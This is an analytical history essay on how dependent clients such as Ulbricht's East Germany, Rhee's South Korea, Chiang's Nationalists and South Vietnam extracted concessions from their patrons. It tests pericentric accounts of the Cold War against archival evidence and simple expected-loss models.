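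Marshall obtained a ceasefire in January 1946, but it broke down within months as the two sides fought over Manchuria. He then applied some pressure. The United States stopped arms shipments for about ten months from the summer of 1946, and it never released a $500 million loan it had set aside for China. But during the embargo it sold Chiang surplus wartime property, originally worth about $900 million, at a steep discount. In December 1946 Marshall warned Chiang that the war would ruin the economy before the army could win it. Chiang replied that he could destroy the Communist forces in eight to ten months. Marshall went home in January 1947 without a coalition.

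Chiang kept receiving money after that. The China Aid Act of April 1948, which his friends in Congress did much to pass, authorised $463 million, including $125 million that he could spend on arms. By the State Department's count, American grants and credits to his government after Japan's surrender came to about $2 billion, but Washington got very little reform in exchange.

But the United States did not do what might have saved Chiang. Marshall, by then secretary of state, told Congress in early 1948 that defeating the Communists would require the United States virtually to take over the Chinese government indefinitely. That autumn the head of the American advisory group reported that the Nationalists had not lost a battle for lack of ammunition or equipment since he arrived, and blamed their leadership. If he was right, more weapons would hardly have reduced the chance of collapse. Washington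 also cared more about Europe, where it was already spending heavily. When Chiang's wife came to Washington in December 1948 to ask for some $3 billion over three years, Truman refused, and by the end of 1949 the Communists held the mainland.

South Vietnam fell in a similar way, though the United States had invested far more in it. Congress prohibited American combat in Indochina from August 1973, so Nixon's letters lost most of their force, and Nixon resigned a year later. When the North attacked in 1975, President Ford asked Congress for $722 million in emergency military aid, but Congress did not provide it. North Vietnamese tanks crashed into the presidential palace in Saigon on 30 April, as *To Build as Well as Destroy* recounts. By then the United States had brought its troops and prisoners home and improved its relations with both Beijing and Moscow, so the loss mattered less to Washington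 than it would have in 1965.

Thieu may also have helped to bring about South Vietnam's collapse by using American fear of it to avoid reform. *Saigon War Politics, 1968–1975* (2025) argues that his government wasted a moment of unity after Tet by monopolising power at the expense of civilian parties. It also argues that the loss of legitimacy among South Vietnam's own anti-communists was decisive for the outcome of the war.

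Afghanistan's government had even less to bargain with by the end. The United States left it out of the withdrawal agreement it made with the Taliban in February 2020. The agreement called for releasing up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners from Afghan jails, which President Ashraf Ghani first refused and then accepted under American pressure. In April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops would leave, despite warnings that the government might not survive. Kabul fell on 15 August. Biden said the next day that Americans should not fight a war that Afghan forces were unwilling to fight for themselves.

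Ghani's government still won a small concession by pleading weakness. It had discouraged an early mass evacuation, warning that it would cause a crisis of confidence, and Biden gave that as one reason for not starting sooner. A patron that decides to leave despite warnings of collapse may still heed them when planning its exit.

### Whether paying prevents collapse

Patrons that give in to a client's threat of collapse assume that their money keeps the client in power. Adam Casey (2020) tested that assumption in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, using data on all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010 to compare how long they survived. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with survival, but Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse.

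Casey's explanation focuses on military coups. The Soviet Union imposed effective coup prevention on its clients, chiefly by putting the army under the ruling party's control and having security services watch its officers. Western patrons gave no comparable help, which left their clients vulnerable to overthrow by armies the patrons paid for. DeSormier similarly argues that American military aid to Diem laid the foundation for the coup that removed him. In *Up in Arms*, Casey goes further and argues that aid to friendly autocracies often backfired.

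The finding does not rule out that Western aid kept some regimes alive. A patron may send the most aid to the governments in greatest danger, which would make even useful aid look useless in a comparison of survival rates. Soviet-style control did not free a client from dependence either. The Soviet-backed Afghan government survived for three years after the Soviet army left in 1989, but fell in 1992 after the aid stopped.

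Still, the Soviet record suggests that the more effective form of support was also more intrusive. American officials in Vietnam considered a combined command and a larger role in running the government, but repeatedly rejected such ideas because they seemed colonial. They settled for money and equipment, which Saigon could accept without changing who held power. South Vietnam's presidents took their own precautions against coups by promoting loyal officers over able ones, which left the army less fit to fight North Vietnam.

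A patron in this position needs to know what is likely to bring its client down. Sending ammunition will help if the danger is a shortage of it, as it partly was in Saigon by 1975. But if the danger is the client's own generals, more money for the army may leave p unchanged or even raise it, and the patron will have paid D and invited F for no benefit.

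## East Germany, the Berlin Wall and the claim that junior allies drove the Cold War

South Vietnam's leaders mostly used their weakness to avoid doing what their patron asked. Some historians make a larger claim, that client states drew the superpowers into conflicts and so helped drive the Cold War. Tony Smith named this the pericentric view in "New Bottles for New Wine", a 2000 article in *Diplomatic History*. East Germany is a demanding test of this view because it could hardly have survived without the Soviet troops on its territory.

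### Smith's junior actors

The orthodox school of the 1950s blamed the Cold War on Soviet expansion, the revisionists of the late 1960s blamed American imperialism, and the later postrevisionists pointed to the international system and the nuclear arms race. Smith objected that all three schools neglected the junior members of the two camps. Kim (2010), in *Syngman Rhee, David Ben-Gurion, and the United States*, quotes his central claim that junior actors "pulled Moscow and Washington into situations they might otherwise have avoided". This passes Baldwin's test for a claim about power because it implies that the superpowers would have stayed out if their junior allies had not drawn them in.

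Smith's junior allies differ widely in power, though. They include Fidel Castro and the Somozas of Nicaragua, but also Mao Zedong and Ernest Bevin. Bevin was foreign secretary of a Britain that still had an empire, so his influence in Washington is poor evidence of what a small client can do.

In *Cold Wars*, Lüthi (2020) goes further and retells the whole conflict around middle powers and smaller actors in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. He notes that the leaders in Moscow and Washington were often only reacting to events, from the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 to Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977. He argues that by the early 1980s regional developments had created the conditions for the Cold War's end, several years before the superpowers understood this.

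But a government can surprise a superpower without gaining anything from it, and Lüthi notes that many of these conflicts had roots outside the Cold War. The Korean War is also a doubtful example of surprise, since Stalin had approved the North's invasion beforehand. Lüthi's evidence is therefore stronger on whether smaller states acted for themselves than on whether they influenced their patrons. The Berlin case can test this second part of Smith's claim.

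### The open border in Berlin

Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, but American, British and French troops occupied its western half. After the Soviets and East Germans fortified the border with West Germany in 1952, Berlin was the only place where people could still move freely between the two sides. More than two million East Germans left for the West between 1949 and 1961.

Walter Ulbricht, the East German party leader, wanted to close this gap as well, but the new Soviet leaders refused in March 1953, two weeks after Stalin's death. Harrison (2004), in *Moscow Stonewalled Until 1961*, reports that they called his plan "politically unacceptable and grossly simplistic" and feared trouble with the Western powers. They told him to make East Germans want to stay by adopting milder policies towards farmers, churchgoers and small businesses. Khrushchev kept recommending this course for years,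 but Ulbricht resisted it.

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to sign a German peace treaty and turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes between West Germany and West Berlin. According to *East Germans Pressured Soviets to Build the Berlin Wall* (Koehn 1998), a report of a lecture by Hope Harrison, Khrushchev thought that a neutral and less capitalist West Berlin would attract fewer refugees. Ulbricht wanted to take over West Berlin or seal it off.

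The six months passed and Khrushchev signed nothing. In 1959 he told Ulbricht that he could wait another year or eighteen months, because "this isn't a key issue for us", as the CIA historian Donald Steury quotes him in *Bitter Measures*. It was much more urgent for Ulbricht because East Germans were fleeing, 120,230 of them in 1959 and 182,278 in 1960 by Harrison's figures. Steury points out that tension over Berlin increased the flow, so Khrushchev's threats were making Ulbricht's problem worse.

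### From disobedience to consent

In September 1960 Ulbricht began to act without telling Moscow, tightening the rules for Western officials and ordinary citizens entering East Berlin. The Soviets were "astounded" and asked him to inform them in future. On 30 November Khrushchev told him that they could not change things unilaterally, because Khrushchev had promised to leave Berlin alone until he met the new American president, John F. Kennedy.

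In his *Letter from Ulbricht to Khrushchev* (1961), dated 18 January, Ulbricht asked for a credit of about 800 million hard-currency marks, repayable from 1966. Without it, he warned, living standards would fall and East Germany would face "serious crisis manifestations". He blamed these difficulties on the reparations East Germany had paid the Soviet Union out of its factories and current production, while West Germany had received American credits. Between 1950 and 1959, West Germany had invested 7,400 marks per head and East Germany only 4,650. He wrote that West Germany's visible prosperity was the main reason about two million people had left East Germany.

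Frederick Kempe argues in *Berlin 1961* that Ulbricht meant this supposedly secret letter to circulate among Soviet leaders and allied parties, to push for bold action in Berlin. Ulbricht complained in it of having to compete with West Germany across an open border, but he did not ask to close the border. He was even willing to accept a two-year interim arrangement for West Berlin. In January he most urgently wanted money and raw materials. Khrushchev replied on 30 January 1961 that they would discuss Ulbricht's proposal for a Warsaw Pact meeting on the peace treaty.

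At a Warsaw Pact meeting in March, Ulbricht asked for permission to close the border. Khrushchev told him to wait for the June summit with Kennedy in Vienna, which produced no agreement on Berlin.

Gerhard Wettig's *Chruschtschows Berlin-Krise 1958 bis 1963* (2006) gives the best account of the next seven weeks. In late June Ulbricht asked for action against the more than 65,000 East Germans who worked in West Berlin, and assured Khrushchev that he did not want to end free movement in the city. The Kremlin put him off. A Soviet diplomat later recalled that Ulbricht then invited the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Pervukhin, to his country house and asked him to tell Khrushchev that if the border stayed open, collapse was inevitable and Ulbricht could no longer guarantee control. The Soviet leadership approved measures against the commuters on 20 July but still did not mention closing the border.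 Two days earlier the East German Politburo had planned a mass rally for 14 August on Potsdamer Platz, on the line that East German troops would seal on the 13th.

Wettig dates Khrushchev's decision to about 24 July, when Khrushchev was on holiday in Crimea. He sent for a detailed map of Berlin, concluded that the border could be closed, and had someone ask Ulbricht what he thought. Ulbricht gladly agreed.

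Khrushchev and Ulbricht met in Moscow on 1 August, and the Soviet minutes are in the University of Maryland's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961). Khrushchev presented closing the border as his own idea, "an iron ring around Berlin". But when he asked how it would work on streets with one side in each half of the city, Ulbricht replied that workers would wall up the houses that opened onto West Berlin, and that the barbed wire had already arrived. Khrushchev left the date to him: "Implement it when you want, we can be ready at any time." He did, however, reject Ulbricht's idea of explaining the economic reasons to East German officials beforehand, because he expected a warning to set off a rush to leave. East German forces closed the border on the night of 12 August.

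### Weakness, disobedience and China

Harrison identifies several sources of Ulbricht's influence, and East Germany's weakness was the most important. Anastas Mikoyan, a close colleague of Khrushchev's, told the East Germans in the summer of 1961 that if socialism did not win in their country, "then we have not won". C in the bargaining inequality was enormous. East Germany was the one place where the two systems competed within a single nation, and Khrushchev told his allies on 4 August that its disappearance would bring the West German army to the Polish border.

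Ulbricht's warnings of collapse varied with the occasion. In the July conversation with Pervukhin, he described the first signs of a revolt. On 1 August, when Khrushchev asked him about Western intelligence reports that conditions were ripe for an uprising, he replied that an uprising was "not realistic", though some damaging incidents were possible. He may have exaggerated in July to get a decision, or played the danger down in August to avoid looking as if he had lost control. Moscow could count the refugees without relying on him, however, and by July more than a thousand were leaving each day.

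Ulbricht's disobedience put pressure on Khrushchev in two ways. His border measures risked a quarrel with the West at a time Khrushchev had not chosen. His refusal to liberalise, which probably mattered more, blocked Moscow's preferred remedy for the exodus. He had also rapidly forced farmers into collectives, and the food shortages that followed gave people another reason to leave. He had therefore helped create the weakness he cited in his appeals to Moscow, although he seems to have believed in the policies that caused it.

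China is the least convincing of East Germany's sources of leverage. The Soviet and Chinese parties were falling out, and according to Koehn, Harrison argued that the East Germans learned to play a "China card" in Moscow. But Ulbricht could not have joined the Chinese camp with a Soviet army on his territory, and China could not have supplied his steel. On 1 August Khrushchev was scornful of Albania, which really was moving towards Beijing. He said that only the Albanians would tell a patron to give or lose their friendship, and that they should "go fleece someone else". Chinese criticism may have helped Ulbricht indirectly, since Khrushchev hoped the Wall would prove that he could stand up to the West.

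### Who decided?

Harrison makes the case for Ulbricht's influence most fully in the 2003 book *Driving the Soviets Up the Wall* and more briefly in the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Building of the Berlin Wall*. Ulbricht asked for the same thing for more than eight years. The Soviets refused, explained why, and reprimanded him when he went ahead in small ways. Pervukhin complained to Moscow of Ulbricht's impatience and "unilateral approach". The East Germans had been drawing up detailed plans since at least January 1961, and the final operation used those plans with Soviet additions. By blocking every other way of keeping people in the country, Ulbricht had manoeuvred the Soviets into a position where they could save their ally only by doing what he wanted. The evidence of Soviet reluctance is especially valuable because it dates from before the decision, when nobody yet had reason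 to shift blame for the Wall. Steury, following Harrison, calls the Wall "almost wholly an East German project".

Wettig rejects this by name. He concedes that Khrushchev twice, in 1958 and 1961, adopted a position that Ulbricht had held for years, and that this looks like giving in to pressure. But each time Khrushchev ignored Ulbricht until he had reached the same conclusion himself. Khrushchev changed his mind in July 1961 because the alternative had become more dangerous. He had meant to stop the refugees by giving East Germany control of the access routes to West Berlin, but on 20 July he received an intelligence report that NATO would resist this, by military force if necessary. The Western powers had meanwhile made it fairly clear that they would fight only for West Berlin and their access to it, so a barrier on the eastern side of the line would carry little risk of war. Harrison's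 2011 essay names Manfred Wilke's *Der Weg zur Mauer*, published the same year, as another work that emphasises the Soviet role. Wilke sets the Wall in the longer history of Germany's division, in which Moscow had the power to decide.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. The bargaining inequality compares conceding with refusing, but Khrushchev had three options: do nothing, build the Wall, or go ahead with the treaty plan. Suppose that doing nothing carried a 40 percent chance of a collapse, which would be a loss of 100 for him, so the expected loss was 40. Suppose also that the Wall meant a loss of 20 in embarrassment, and that the treaty plan meant no loss unless it led to war, which would be a loss of 1,000. If the chance of war was 1 percent, the treaty plan had an expected loss of 10 and was the best choice. If it was 3 percent, the expected loss was 30 and the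 Wall was better. In both cases the threat of collapse rules out doing nothing, and the choice between the treaty and the Wall depends on the risk of war.

On this reading, Harrison explains why Khrushchev had to act and why a detailed plan was ready, while Wettig explains why he chose it in July rather than March. Ulbricht's pressure had been fairly constant for years, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. The number of refugees had also risen, partly because of Ulbricht's policies and partly because of Khrushchev's threats. In Wettig's account, Ulbricht still had considerable influence over what Khrushchev wanted, but more through persuasion than extortion. Khrushchev could not believe that socialism was the less efficient system, so he needed another explanation for East Germany's poor performance, and Ulbricht persuaded him that the open border was to blame.

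Khrushchev later told Hans Kroll, the West German ambassador, "The Wall was ordered by me due to Ulbricht's pressing wish." The first half of the remark supports Wettig and the second half supports Harrison, but it is weak evidence for either. It comes from Kroll's memoirs, and Khrushchev had reason to shift some of the blame while still appearing to be in charge. He had planned to tell the public the opposite. On 1 August he proposed a communiqué in which the socialist countries would ask East Germany to close the border, so that Ulbricht would be acting "at our request". His version of who had asked whom evidently depended on his audience. However, a Soviet general who helped plan the operation gave an account similar to the one Kroll heard, telling Wilke and a colleague that Ulbricht had asked many times and that Khrushchev had long been unwilling. This makes it hard to doubt that Ulbricht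 asked, but it does not settle how much his requests mattered.

### The treaty Ulbricht did not get

Ulbricht had also wanted the separate peace treaty and control of the access routes, which would have let East Germany decide who and what reached West Berlin. Khrushchev had publicly promised both since 1958. In August 1961 the two leaders still saw the border closure as a first step towards both goals. Khrushchev disliked the barrier and thought of it as temporary.

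But once the Wall had stopped the exodus, Khrushchev no longer needed the treaty to save East Germany, and the risk of war remained. In late September 1961 he told Ulbricht to avoid new measures that could worsen the situation in Berlin, but Ulbricht was still proposing further measures at the end of October. That winter Time reported that Khrushchev had quietly dropped his end-of-year deadline for the treaty. He never signed it, and he later accepted the four powers' rights in Berlin again, taking back what he had promised in 1958. Ulbricht resented this but had to put up with it.

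East Germany's economic weakness and Ulbricht's disobedience had helped him get the Wall, but they now hurt his chances of getting the treaty. East Germany bought special steel and other essential goods from West Germany, and Ulbricht and Khrushchev both expected an embargo if they signed. Wettig considers this weakness a major reason Khrushchev gave up the treaty. In Harrison's account, Khrushchev also did not want an "aggressive, unruly" ally to be able to disrupt his relations with Washington. Ulbricht had tightened border controls without permission, which made him a poor choice to control Western traffic. In terms of the inequality, he had raised F by showing what he would do with the next concession. Harrison even suggests that Khrushchev agreed to the Wall partly to restrain Ulbricht.

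Berlin therefore fits Smith's claim only in part. Khrushchev started the crisis with the ultimatum of 1958, which Wettig says he decided on alone. Ulbricht did push him into a propaganda defeat he had wanted to avoid, but not into a war. The Wall gave Khrushchev a way out of the more dangerous confrontation, and he refused when Ulbricht tried to draw him further into it.

### The clients who lost

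The evidence supports pericentrism when a patron's own papers show that it planned something else, resisted its client, and changed course because of something the client did. The case is weaker if the patron changed course because its own burdens had changed, or if the same client pushed just as hard for something more burdensome and failed. Historians still disagree about Berlin because both kinds of evidence exist. They have also had to work with uneven sources, since the record of the 1 August meeting became available only in 2009, after both Harrison and Wettig had published their main books on the crisis.

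The larger difficulty is the choice of cases. East Germany's leader got his way in August 1961, but he had made the same request in March 1953 and March 1961 and failed both times. A study of August 1961 alone would miss those failures. Kim's thesis has this problem on a larger scale. Kim tests pericentrism on South Korea's Syngman Rhee and Israel's David Ben-Gurion, and argues that their similarities suggest a general pattern in American alliances. Both men defied Washington and won large concessions, so the comparison can suggest how defiance succeeds but not how often it does so.

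A fair test of the claim that junior allies drove the Cold War would start with clients' requests, as Elias started with patrons' requests, and would include the cases in which patrons refused or punished their clients. The Soviet Union cut off aid to Albania in 1961. Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced on 1 November 1956 that his country was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops overthrew his government three days later. The Hungarian Revolution did surprise the superpowers, as Lüthi says, but Nagy was removed from office and later executed for his defiance.

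## Syngman Rhee's sabotage of the Korean armistice

What the United States wanted most in 1953 was to end the Korean War by an armistice with China and North Korea, which would mean little unless South Korea kept to it. Unlike Walter Ulbricht, who could not close the border in Berlin without Soviet consent, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, could damage his patron's main goal without anyone's consent.

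A client in this position has spoiling power, because it can make its patron's promises to the enemy worthless. By the end of the war, South Koreans made up 64 percent of the ground forces on their side and Americans 32 percent, according to Hwang's *The United States – Republic of Korea Security Relationship*. The South Koreans served under an American general in the United Nations Command because Rhee had handed over operational command of his forces in July 1950. If he took them back and kept fighting, there would be no ceasefire on most of the front.

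A client's power to spoil a deal depends partly on how the enemy would respond. In the bargaining inequality, p becomes the chance that the client acts multiplied by the chance that the enemy then abandons the deal. Suppose the client is certain to act, and the patron would lose 100 if the armistice failed and 15 in all by conceding to the client. If the enemy has a 50 percent chance of abandoning the deal, the patron's expected loss from refusing is 50, so it concedes. If the enemy wants peace so badly that the chance is only 10 percent, the expected loss is 10, so the patron refuses.

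### A threat to fight on alone

Rhee wanted all of Korea under his government and feared that the Americans would leave after a truce. He first tried to bargain. Hwang recounts that in March 1952 Rhee offered to accept the American position on the talks in return for more military aid and a mutual security pact. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought a treaty unnecessary while enough UN troops were in Korea.

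A year later the Communist side offered to settle the last big dispute, over prisoners of war who refused to go home. Rhee's government organized large street demonstrations against a truce. In late April his ambassador told Washington that if an armistice left Chinese troops in Korea, Rhee would withdraw his forces from the UN Command and fight on, alone if necessary.

Rhee's own army doubted that it could fight without the Americans. According to the CIA's *Reaction of Syngman Rhee to Truce Talks*, Rhee asked his generals on 21 April to plan for doing so, and his chief of staff, Paek Sun-yop, asked him to wait until the army was larger. General Mark Clark, the UN commander, talked to Rhee privately a few days later and thought he was bluffing. Clark later estimated that a South Korean offensive would run out of supplies in about three days. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying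 it out would ruin the client first.

By mid-May Clark had concluded that Rhee was really bargaining for a security pact, more aid and a visible part in the talks. Eisenhower still refused to offer a pact. On 25 May Clark and the American ambassador, Ellis Briggs, told Rhee the final terms, on which nobody had consulted him. Prisoners who refused to go home would pass to a commission of five neutral nations, Indian troops would guard them, and Communist representatives could try to change their minds. The official US Army history, reproduced by Korean War Online, describes the news as a severe shock to Rhee. Clark warned Washington that Rhee might now let the Korean prisoners go.

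### Operation Everready

General Maxwell Taylor, commander of the US Eighth Army in Korea, drew up a plan for dealing with Rhee by force. *Outline Plan Everready* (Taylor, 1953) covered three situations, in which South Korean troops stopped responding to orders, acted independently or turned on the UN forces. The possible measures began with a talk to the South Korean chief of staff and escalated to cutting off fuel and ammunition to disobedient units, grounding the air force, arresting "dissident" leaders and finally proclaiming a military government in the name of the United Nations.

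American diplomats and service chiefs discussed the plan on 29 May, and the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* shows how unattractive their choices were. Clark was prepared to take Rhee into custody in an extreme emergency. Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the region, asked what authority the United States had to take over the Korean government, and whether doing so would make the United States the aggressor. Paek was in Washington, and the acting South Korean chief of staff seemed likely to side with Rhee. If the Americans withdrew instead, the Communists might attack them as they left.

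The remaining option was a treaty. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, disliked the idea because offering one would mean admitting that Rhee had the "whip hand", and said he would rather arrest Rhee. Admiral Donald Duncan thought a treaty might be worth it, since a break with Rhee could end in military disaster. U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, pointed out that the United States need only promise to negotiate a treaty, and could keep using it to press Rhee until it was concluded.

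Eddleman (1953) reports in *Memorandum for the Record* that the secretaries of state and defence met with their advisers at eleven the next morning, rejected a UN military government and recommended the treaty. Eisenhower approved it before noon. Rhee would have to accept the armistice, cooperate in carrying it out, and leave his forces under UN command until both governments agreed otherwise.

Eisenhower had turned down the same treaty about a week earlier. Since then, Clark had cabled a list of the damage Rhee could do, and Johnson had remarked that the president might not have fully appreciated that danger before. The list seems to have done more to change the decision than any argument about Korea's long-term value. A conditional promise to negotiate also looked far better than a coup in the middle of a war, and a treaty might help restrain Rhee later.

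This is good evidence of reverse leverage. Fear of what Rhee might do was behind the idea of a pact from the start. Astri Suhrke observes that American generals were already suggesting one in April, which seems to count against reverse leverage, but according to the Army history, General Thomas Herren made that suggestion because he was afraid Rhee would do something rash.

Eisenhower made the offer in his *Letter to President Syngman Rhee of Korea* (1953), dated 6 June. He said he would negotiate a treaty "promptly after the conclusion and acceptance of an armistice", like the American treaties with the Philippines and with Australia and New Zealand. He also promised economic aid, subject to congressional approval, but said that the United States would pursue unification only by peaceful means.

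Rhee answered on 17 June that he could not accept the treaty if it meant agreeing to the armistice. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he also asked Briggs to pass on his argument that the United States owed Korea a pact because it had given Japan a free hand in Korea in 1904, agreed to divide the country in 1945, and encouraged the invasion of 1950 by saying that Korea lay outside its defence perimeter.

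### The prisoner release

That night South Korean guards let about 25,000 North Korean prisoners out of four camps, and most disappeared into the local population. Counts differ, partly because escapes went on for days. Time magazine reported 27,000. According to the Army history, the number of Koreans in the camps who refused repatriation fell from about 35,400 on 17 June to 8,600 at the end of the month. Sixty-one prisoners died in the escape attempts. On the day of the first escapes, staff officers at Panmunjom, where the two sides were negotiating, agreed on the last paragraphs of the armistice.

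Releasing prisoners of war was a much more believable way for Rhee to spoil the truce than marching north. It required little of him and no mutiny by his army. Earlier in June he had put a trusted general in charge of the military police, who answered to his government and not to the UN Command. He told Clark in his letter of 18 June, *The President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee)*, that a warning "would have only embarrassed you". Clark accused him of breaking a promise to consult, but Rhee replied that the promise covered only the withdrawal of his forces.

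According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 150th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower said that morning that the United States seemed to have "acquired another enemy instead of a friend". He was sending Rhee a message that threatened "other arrangements" if Rhee did not accept the UN Command's authority, but he told the council that he would not tell Rhee the Americans were leaving. Vice President Nixon insisted that they had to stay. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, guessed that the Communists wanted an armistice enough to overlook the release.

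Dulles told South Korea's prime minister the same day that the prisoners "were to be released anyway" after a short time under the neutral commission (Young 1953, *Memorandum of Conversation*). Dulles concluded that Rhee's real purpose was to wreck the armistice. The Communist commanders asked whether the UN Command could control the South Korean government and army, and the Command could not honestly say that it could.

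American officers in Korea were probably less surprised by the release than they claimed. Clark sympathised with the prisoners and had urged Washington to insist on freeing them as soon as the armistice took effect. On 12 May, Rhee had asked him about having the guards release the prisoners. Clark decided against replacing the South Korean guards with Americans, partly because Americans might then have to use force on men fleeing Communist rule. When American troops took over the camps, they had orders to use riot control methods but not to shoot.

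According to later research in the camp records, the US Army expected a probable release of prisoners and had deliberately planned to respond with restraint. This would make the Army complicit, although the research found no evidence of formal collusion with Rhee. If the research is right, the release is weaker evidence of a client overpowering its patron, because the people who might have stopped it had already decided not to try very hard. But the White House did not share the commanders' tolerance and feared losing the armistice.

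### Robertson's mission

Briggs thought the United States now had to either be ready to remove Rhee's opposition by drastic measures or "let Rhee win ball game". In *The Ambassador in Korea (Briggs) to the Commander in Chief*, he also warned that hinting at extreme measures without being able to follow through would be ruinous. Washington instead sent Robertson to talk to Rhee.

Rhee had already told Clark that he could support an armistice even though he could not sign one. On 26 June he gave Robertson four conditions: the transfer of the remaining Korean prisoners to the demilitarised zone before the neutral commission took them over, a limit of about 90 days on the political conference after the armistice, economic aid with an army of about twenty divisions, and an immediate guarantee of a defence pact. Robertson reported in his telegram, *The Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern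 Affairs (Robertson)* (1953), that he told Rhee the time limit was impossible.

The next day Rhee admitted that Eisenhower had met all his conditions, and then made further demands (F). Robertson reported that by 1 July Rhee wanted the United States to promise to resume the war if the political conference failed.

Clark thought the concessions had gone far enough. He had authority to conclude the armistice without Rhee and to let South Korea's leaders think that the UN forces meant to leave. He moved troops, slowed supplies and held back equipment for the South Korean army's last four new divisions. On 8 July the Communists agreed to resume the talks, although they were "not entirely satisfied" with what the Americans had told them about South Korea.

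This reply removed much of Rhee's power to sabotage the armistice, because it showed that the enemy would tolerate a good deal from him. On 9 July he wrote that he could not sign the truce but "we shall not obstruct it", provided that nothing done under it threatened South Korea's survival. Robertson left on 12 July with Rhee's written assurance. Less than a week before the two sides signed the armistice on 27 July, Rhee's ministers were still making demands and implying that they might abandon the understanding. South Korea did not sign. Dulles then flew to Seoul, where he and the South Korean foreign minister initialled the treaty on 8 August.

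### What Rhee asked for and what he got

| Rhee's demand | American position before the release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A defence treaty, preferably before the armistice and with NATO's wording | A treaty after he accepted the armistice | A treaty after the armistice, close to the Philippine one |
| Economic aid | Offered without a figure | Long-term aid, starting with $200 million |
| An army of twenty divisions | Approved in May, if he cooperated | Confirmed |
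| Freedom for Korean prisoners who refused to go home | Neutral custody first | Rhee freed about three-quarters of them |
| No Indian troops or Communist officials in South Korea | Refused | The remaining prisoners went to the demilitarised zone |
| A time limit on the political conference | No agreement | A joint walkout after 90 days without progress |
| Chinese withdrawal and unification before an armistice | Refused | He dropped both |
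| A promise to resume the war if the conference failed | Not yet raised | He did not get it |

The treaty gave Rhee a weaker guarantee than NATO members had. Each side recognised that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area would endanger its own peace and safety, and promised to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". *The Origins and Evolution of the Korean-American Alliance* (Tucker, 1998) notes that Rhee did not get the automatic response he wanted. The Senate added an understanding that the United States had to help only against an external attack on territory lawfully under South Korean control, so the treaty did not cover a war that Rhee started.

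Rhee also had to leave his troops under foreign command, after threatening for months to take them back. His ministers "reacted violently" to an early American draft because it seemed to hand over the army permanently, according to a telegram in the State Department's records (1953). In his letter of 9 July, Rhee gave up command only by implication. In August he agreed to leave his forces under the UN Command until the treaty came into force. *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter* (Yungblud and Sadakov, 2021) examines the two governments' further bargaining over aid and the treaty between June and November 1954. In the agreement that ended those talks, South Korea left its forces under UN operational control for as long as the UN Command was responsible for its defence.

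### What the release added

Eisenhower had offered the treaty and the aid twelve days before Rhee released the prisoners, so the release cannot explain either offer. The $200 million is also doubtful evidence that the release won Rhee more aid, because a mission that Eisenhower had sent to Korea in April was already recommending a billion dollars over three years.

The release and the hard bargaining that followed probably won Rhee some smaller concessions. The Americans accepted a time limit that Robertson had called impossible, and they kept Indian troops off South Korean soil. In May they had wanted Rhee to accept the armistice and help carry it out, but in July they settled for a qualified promise not to obstruct it.

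Escaping in June made less difference to the prisoners than it might appear. *The Hijacked War* records that 7,574 North Koreans who still refused repatriation were freed in January 1954, so most of those who had not escaped waited only seven months longer. Rhee feared that Communist persuasion would work on many of them, but it mostly failed. The war went on for 39 days after the first escapes. In mid-July a large Chinese offensive fell mainly on South Korean divisions and drove them back, which weakened Rhee's claim that they could fight alone.

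The Army history concludes that Rhee could have won everything through diplomacy and that his campaign only made it harder for Washington to yield gracefully. This seems largely right about the prisoner release but wrong about the treaty. Rhee had quietly asked for a pact in 1952 without success, and Eisenhower was still refusing in May 1953. Tucker credits the treaty to Rhee's skill at manipulating reluctant officials, which better fits the record of 29 and 30 May. But Tucker also links Eisenhower's treaty pledge to the release, although the offer came first.

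In *The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers*, Chang Jin Park ranks South Korea's techniques, putting moral suasion first, public appeals for help and cooperation next, and refusal to cooperate near the bottom. This need not contradict accounts that credit defiance, because the low rating for refusal makes sense if it is measured against what Rhee wanted. Park thinks Rhee released the prisoners mainly to break up the talks and reunify Korea by force, and in this he failed completely.

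The case for moral suasion is harder to accept. Rhee's moral claim was much the same in March 1952, when Acheson saw no need for a treaty, as in May 1953, when Eisenhower changed his mind within days. By then a truce was close, and Clark had explained how easily Rhee could spoil it. South Korea's sacrifices may have made it easier for Americans to justify a treaty to themselves and to the Senate, but they do not explain the timing of the offer. Park's categories also do not easily accommodate the technique that seems to have worked best, a threat of refusal that Rhee had not yet carried out.

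## Taiwan's offshore islands and the risk of an unwanted war

Chiang Kai-shek gained leverage over Eisenhower largely through where he stationed his army, whereas Syngman Rhee had gained it by threatening to act. Chiang's Nationalist government had held only Taiwan and some smaller islands since losing the Chinese civil war, and by 1958 nearly a third of its forces were on islands close to the Communist-held coast. If these coastal islands fell, Chiang would lose those troops too, and Eisenhower feared that the government on Taiwan would not survive the shock.

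A client that places its troops this way raises C, the damage its patron would suffer by staying out. Suppose that helping to defend an outpost would do the patron 15 units of damage, mostly through the risk of war, and that without help the outpost has a 50 percent chance of falling. If only a small garrison is there, its loss might do the patron 10 units of damage. The expected damage from staying out is then 5, so the patron stays out. If the client moves a third of its army in, the outpost is harder to capture and its chance of falling drops to 30 percent, but its loss would now do the patron 60 units of damage. The expected damage from staying out rises to 18, so the patron helps. Patrons often station a few of their own soldiers in a client's country so that any attack would draw the patron in. Chiang got a similar effect with his own soldiers, at the risk of losing them.

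### The islands and their garrison

Quemoy lies just off the port of Xiamen, and Matsu is further north, near Fuzhou. The US Navy concluded in a 1953 report that none of the 25 offshore islands then in Nationalist hands was essential to Taiwan's defence (Elleman 2019, *Taiwan's Offshore Islands*). Quemoy and Matsu could be used to hamper an invasion fleet gathering at Xiamen and Fuzhou, but warships could do most of that. The Nationalists mainly used the islands for raids, spying and psychological warfare.

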